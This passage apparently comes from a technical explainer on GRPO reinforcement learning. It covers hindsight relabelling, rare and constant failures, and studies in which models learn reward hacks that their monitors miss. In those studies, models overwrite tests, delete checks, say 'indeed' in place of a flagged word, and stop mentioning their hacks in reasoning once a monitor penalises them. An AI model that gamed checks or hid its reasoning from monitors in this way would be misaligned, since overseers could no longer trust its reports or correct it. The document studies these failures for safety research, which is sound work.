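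The comparison covers one dataset, and the two methods differ in more than who writes the answers, since only GRPO used a separate reward model. A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception, probably because it learned more precisely which lies the detector missed. The detector often gave the trained models' lies higher suspicion scores than true answers, so a stricter threshold could still have caught many of them, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

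### Failures relabelled as successes at another goal

A trainer can also change the goal while keeping the reward accurate. In hindsight relabelling, an agent that fails at its task trains on the attempt as if its goal had been whatever it did achieve. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) traces the idea to hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for tasks with rare rewards.

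*AgentHER* (2026) applies this relabeling to language-model agents. One model reads a summary of what the agent did and writes a new user request that the attempt would satisfy perfectly. The request has to sound like one a real user might make. A second model then checks every claim in the request against the record of the attempt.

GRPO also needs every attempt in a group to be graded against the same instruction, because it compares attempts with one another. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels groups of robot attempts whose average reward is low. A model generates an instruction that describes what the robot did in a video of one attempt, and the method grades every attempt in the group against that instruction. Suppose a robot should put a red block in a bowl and fails eight times, but in three of those attempts it puts a blue block there. Under the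 instruction "put the blue block in the bowl", those three get an advantage of +1.291 and the other five get −0.775. If each attempt had its own instruction, all eight could count as successes and the contrast would disappear again.

This teaches the robot to put the blue block in the bowl when someone asks for it. Some of what it learns, such as how to grip a block and where the bowl is, should carry over to the red block. But the update raises the probability of the attempt given the new instruction and doesn't use the original one. All eight attempts still have an advantage of zero on the original task, so training on that task doesn't discourage reaching for the wrong block. Because the two instructions are similar, training on the new one could even make that mistake more likely, depending on how well the model tells them apart.

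The same gap appears when the goal is a list of requirements. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) rewrites an instruction to keep only the requirements that the answer met. If a user asks for a French summary of under 100 words without commas, and the answer contains commas but meets the other requirements, the rewritten instruction drops the comma requirement. The model gets credit for the language and the length, but this example can't teach it to avoid commas. The method therefore also trains on the original instructions, and the paper describes the result as learning preferences between instructions as well as between answers. The same answer fails the original instruction and passes the rewritten one, so comparing the two can draw the model's attention to the requirement it missed.

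*Off-Context GRPO* calls its method the mirror image of hindsight relabelling. The method changes the prompt before the attempt to make success more likely, then adjusts the update so that it applies to the original goal. Hindsight relabelling has no such adjustment. An agent that deletes a user's files when asked to tidy a folder could train on the attempt as a correct response to "delete these files". It would learn to delete files on request, but would be just as likely to delete them the next time someone asked it to tidy up, unless what it learned carried over to that request.

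## Rare, constant and undetected behaviours

GRPO can train a model out of a behaviour only if some rollouts in a group show it, others don't, and the grader scores the two differently. A rare behaviour seldom appears in any rollout, a constant one appears in all of them, and an undetected one earns the same reward as good work.

### Failures that seldom appear

If a model shows a behaviour with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1−p)^G. Wong and colleagues' coding model overwrote its tests in 0.09% of answers before training. The table compares that rate with others, using the same team's groups of 16, batches of 256 and first runs of 200 batches, and assuming that each rate stays constant.

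| How often the behaviour occurs | Appears in a group | Appears in a batch | Appears in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 92% | Almost certain |
| 0.09% | 1.4% | 21% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.026% | 5% |

At a rate of 0.09%, a full run would contain about 46 overwritten tests, which was enough for GRPO to reinforce the behaviour. A one-in-a-million behaviour would probably never appear during the run, so training could neither reinforce nor discourage it directly. But a model that answers ten million requests a day would still show it about ten times.

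When a rare failure does appear, GRPO gives it a large negative advantage. In a group of 16 with one failure, the failure gets −3.87 and each pass gets +0.26. This is the lowest advantage possible in a group of that size. A larger penalty can't lower it further, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty.

This limit matters when some failures are far worse than others. Suppose a group has eight passes, seven ordinary failures and one rollout that deletes a user's files. If each pass earns 1 and every failure earns 0, passes get an advantage of +1 and all failures, including the deletion, get −1. If the deletion earns −10 instead, its advantage falls to −3.81, but passes get only +0.43 and ordinary failures get +0.05. The larger penalty therefore shrinks the gap between passes and ordinary failures from 2 to about 0.4.

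Progress also slows as a failure becomes rarer. Let f be the failure rate on a prompt the model otherwise always solves. Let D be the average score (the gradient of the log-probability) of its successes minus that of its failures. A fraction of about 16f of the groups contain one failure, which makes GRPO's expected update about 3.87f·D. In a simple model where a single logit controls the failure, each halving of f requires about the same number of observed failures, and therefore twice as many rollouts as the previous halving. Reducing f from one in a hundred to one in a million takes about 13 halvings, and the last requires about 4,000 times as many rollouts as the first.

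### Looking for rare failures on purpose

An overseer can avoid some of this waiting by making the failure more common during training. If a special prompt raises a one-in-a-million behaviour to one in ten, 81% of groups of 16 will contain it. But the model may then learn to avoid the behaviour only when given that prompt, just as models trained with hints may improve only when given the hint.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a second model instead of a special prompt. Its method, RePULSe, trains the second model to find answers that would earn a very low reward, then makes the main model less likely to give them. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad answers than standard reinforcement learning, even though the main model received half as many updates. It also appeared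 to make the main model more resistant to an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to the prompt.

Measuring a very rare behaviour is as hard as training against it. One of the paper's evaluations sampled five answers to each of 10,000 new prompts. If a model gave no bad answers in those 50,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 17,000 at the 95% confidence level.

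### Behaviours that appear in every rollout

Suppose a model starts every answer with a compliment to the user, and an overseer subtracts 2 from the reward each time. Every reward in the group falls by the same amount as the mean, so the advantages don't change, however large the penalty is.

Other on-policy methods have the same problem on average, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. GRPO differs in that the penalty cancels exactly in every group. In REINFORCE without a baseline, the penalty pushes down the probability of every sampled answer, and these pushes cancel only over many samples. They may by chance make an answer without the compliment more likely, but they don't systematically favour one. Comparing rollouts across the whole batch doesn't help either, because the penalty is still the same for every answer to a given prompt.

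A nearly constant behaviour is hard to correct because its alternative is rare. If one answer in a thousand leaves out the compliment, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain such an answer. When one does appear, it gets an advantage of +3.87 if the other 15 are penalised and all 16 are otherwise equally good. If a monitor with a continuous score penalises some compliments slightly less than others, GRPO amplifies those differences, and the model may learn to flatter users in whichever words the monitor penalises least.

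Demonstrations can introduce an alternative that the model never samples. When a trainer fine-tunes on a written answer, the update to the logit of each token is 1 minus that token's current probability, so the least probable tokens get the largest updates. If a few demonstrations raise the share of answers without compliments to 5%, 56% of groups will contain at least one such answer, and training can continue with GRPO. A DPO pair also works if an overseer removes the compliment from the preferred answer and keeps it in the rejected one.

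Some evidence that demonstrations matter this much in practice comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini model on Gemini's usual demonstration data, without the later training stages. They found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and this fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. The result fits the argument about contrast but doesn't test it. The team also warned against assuming the same for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

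### When a lesson carries over to other prompts

A behaviour that is constant on one prompt may vary on another. The model might compliment every user who shares a poem but only half of those who share code. Penalising compliments has no direct effect on the poetry prompts, but it discourages compliments about code. Because the same parameters produce both kinds of compliment, this may also make the model compliment poems less often.

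Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this effect in a model small enough to compute exactly. They use a known formula for how training on every prompt changes one answer. For a small step, the log-probability of answer y to prompt x changes in proportion to

the average over all prompts x′ of Cov( r(x′, y′), s(y | x)·s(y′ | x′) )

where y′ is an answer the model might give to x′, r is its reward, s is an answer's score, and the product of the two scores measures how much training on y′ affects y. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, its covariance is zero and that prompt contributes nothing. But other prompts can still change the behaviour there, as long as their answers earn different rewards and the scores are related.

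A transformer with 101,706 parameters had to solve 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In one condition, every problem had its own wrong answer, and in another, all 64 shared the same one. Both conditions had the same number of grading errors, so any difference in results had to come from how the errors were spread.

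Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. Afterwards, this fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but it was 16.0% when all the problems shared one. The baseline makes a wrong answer less likely on problems where it is rejected and, because the parameters are shared, also on the problem where it is accepted. This effect is absent when the answer is accepted on every problem.

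Under simplifying assumptions, training makes a shared mistake more likely when the share of problems on which it passes is higher than the model's overall pass rate. A mistake that passes on 30% of problems would become more common while the model's pass rate is 20%, then less common once it reaches 60%. The real condition also depends on where the model already makes the mistake and how strongly the problems affect one another.

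Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model to check that sharing parameters was responsible. With separate copies, the number of problems that accepted the same mistake made almost no difference. Their main result for a mistake shared by all problems was uncertain, since the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and the median was below the starting rate. The effect was much clearer with ordinary GRPO and groups of eight. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own mistake and rose by 66 points when all problems shared one.

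The experiment also suggests that repairing a grader well depends on which errors are removed, not only how many. The team compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the mistake that all problems shared led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the mistakes specific to each problem led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The grader gave an average reward of at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching the reward would not have noticed the difference.

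These results come from a toy model trained from scratch on data with planted mistakes, where each shared mistake was the same two-digit answer across problems. At the two highest learning rates, even mistakes specific to one problem became more common. A compliment about a poem and a compliment about code have less in common than two identical numbers, so the experiment shows how a lesson can carry over but not how far it would in a large model.

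### Hacks that the monitor never flags

A penalty can also shift a model from a hack that the monitor detects to one that it misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Khalifa and colleagues' number game, in which the model can cheat by editing the test or the problem. Their monitor flagged every answer that replaced the test with one that always passes. It missed all other hacks, such as deleting the check that each number appears exactly once.

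With a penalty on flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26% of its answers. The size of the penalty made little difference. Someone relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking.

Ward and colleagues also tested six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the model answered simple questions about objects and earned a small bonus for using words such as "actually" or "indeed" in answers about colours. The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed".

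| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Reward | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No |

With a penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. Across the six tasks, filtering failed in the same way. It removes the reward for flagged hacks, but unflagged hacks stay in the group and still score higher than honest answers.

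### Training a part of the model to throw away

Ward and colleagues' alternative, GRAFT, changes which parameters learn from a flagged rollout and leaves the reward unchanged. It adds two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to a frozen model. After training, the developer keeps the retain adapter and removes the forget adapter.

1. The model generates a group of rollouts with both adapters active.
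2. The monitor flags the hacks it can detect.
3. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters.
4. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength to make up for the missing update to the other adapter.
5. The model also trains on a separate set of tasks with only the retain adapter active, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter.

GRAFT also leaves flagged rollouts out of the group's mean, but not out of its standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four honest solutions, six flagged hacks and six honest failures, and each solution or hack earns a reward of 1.

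| Rollout | Number | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in GRAFT | Adapters it updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 4 | +0.775 | +1.239 | Both |
| Flagged hack | 6 | +0.775 | +1.239 | Forget only |
| Honest failure | 6 | −1.291 | −0.826 | Both |

The ten rollouts that update the retain adapter would have a total advantage of −4.65 under GRPO, but their total is zero under GRAFT. A flagged hack also keeps its positive advantage, so a missed hack scores no better than a caught one, and training does not favour hacks that escape the monitor.

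The table shows how often the model hacked in the number game.

| Training | Answers that hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged hacks | About 26% |
| Two adapters, but every rollout updates both | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without the separate tasks | 0.4% |

The model trained with GRAFT replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers before the developer removed the forget adapter. Removing the adapter eliminated almost all of this hacking, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. Removing one of two adapters isn't enough by itself, since when every rollout had updated both, the model still hacked in about 22% of its answers after one was removed.

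GRAFT still rewards unflagged hacks and lets them update the retain adapter, so its success needs an explanation. In the number game, the model already earned full reward from the flagged hack, so it had little to gain from finding another, and unflagged hacks never became common. In some of the toy tasks, however, the model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest two possible explanations but have little direct evidence for either. The forget adapter may already make those hacks likely, which leaves less for the retain adapter to learn, or it may absorb most of each update.

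The method fails if what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks doesn't extend to those the monitor misses. In an addition task, swapping which words the monitor could detect led to a hacking rate of about 60%. The method also can't help if hacking becomes constant. In one version of a sorting task, the model learned to copy the unsorted list in every answer, which left no sorted answers to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it made sorting worth trying.

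The comparison with penalties also somewhat favours GRAFT, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors where penalties lead to undetected hacking. Their monitors followed simple rules, and a judge model might have less predictable blind spots. GRAFT often did worse than a penalty on the intended task. When only half the prompts in the number game allowed hacking, inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT.

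The team also applied routing to SFT, where there is no reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of agents doing programming tasks, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to hack. The model trained with GRAFT never hacked. Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning hacked on about 30% of tasks, as did a model trained after a perfect filter had removed every hack from the data. Filtering had left no examples of hacks to learn from, so the model was as willing to hack on request as before. Each method had only one training run. Also, refusing to hack when a user asks for it isn't always desirable. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

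### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often reveals a hack that would be hard to spot in the answer. If a monitor reads the reasoning and penalises any hacks it finds, a hack that the model mentions gets a lower reward than one it doesn't mention. GRPO can then teach the model to stop mentioning its hacks.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of the training of Argon or any other production model.

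During the run, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. That comparison is the best evidence that the penalty caused the change.

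The 61% fall may overstate the drop in openly mentioned hacks. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The model may have used fewer suspicious words for each hack it still mentioned. Either way, a monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while hacking was probably increasing. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

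### Toxic text removed before training

Developers often remove toxic text from pretraining data so that the model won't learn to write it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that this can make toxicity harder to correct later. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for toxic content, in amounts from 0% to 25%.

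Models trained on more toxic text wrote more of it. But probes reading the models' activations also detected toxicity more accurately in a model trained on data that was 25% toxic than in one trained on no toxic text. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more parts of the model became especially good at distinguishing toxic text. The researchers then steered the models by shifting the activations in those parts away from toxicity during writing. With steering, models trained on a moderate amount of toxic text wrote less of it than models trained on none.

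The researchers think that a model trained on few examples of a concept represents it along directions it also uses for unrelated concepts. Steering the model away from toxicity then damages its other abilities. With more examples, toxicity gets a more distinct direction, which is easier to change on its own. In a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, adding examples of a rare type of sequence likewise made the representation of that type overlap less with those of other types.

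Toxic posts in pretraining help in a different way from the contrast that GRPO learns from. Pretraining has no rewards, and it makes the toxic posts more likely, just as it does any other text. They help only because the model learns to represent toxicity clearly, and a developer can use that representation later. In a GRPO group, a failure directly trains the model away from repeating it. Filtering out the failure removes that training signal without necessarily affecting what the model knows.

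Toxic pretraining data could still affect contrast indirectly. If it raised the share of toxic answers from 0.1% to 2%, the chance that a group of 16 contains one would rise from 1.6% to 28%, giving GRPO more to learn from. Clearer representations might also make probes better monitors. The experiments don't test either possibility, because they used prompts and steering, not reinforcement learning, to correct the models.
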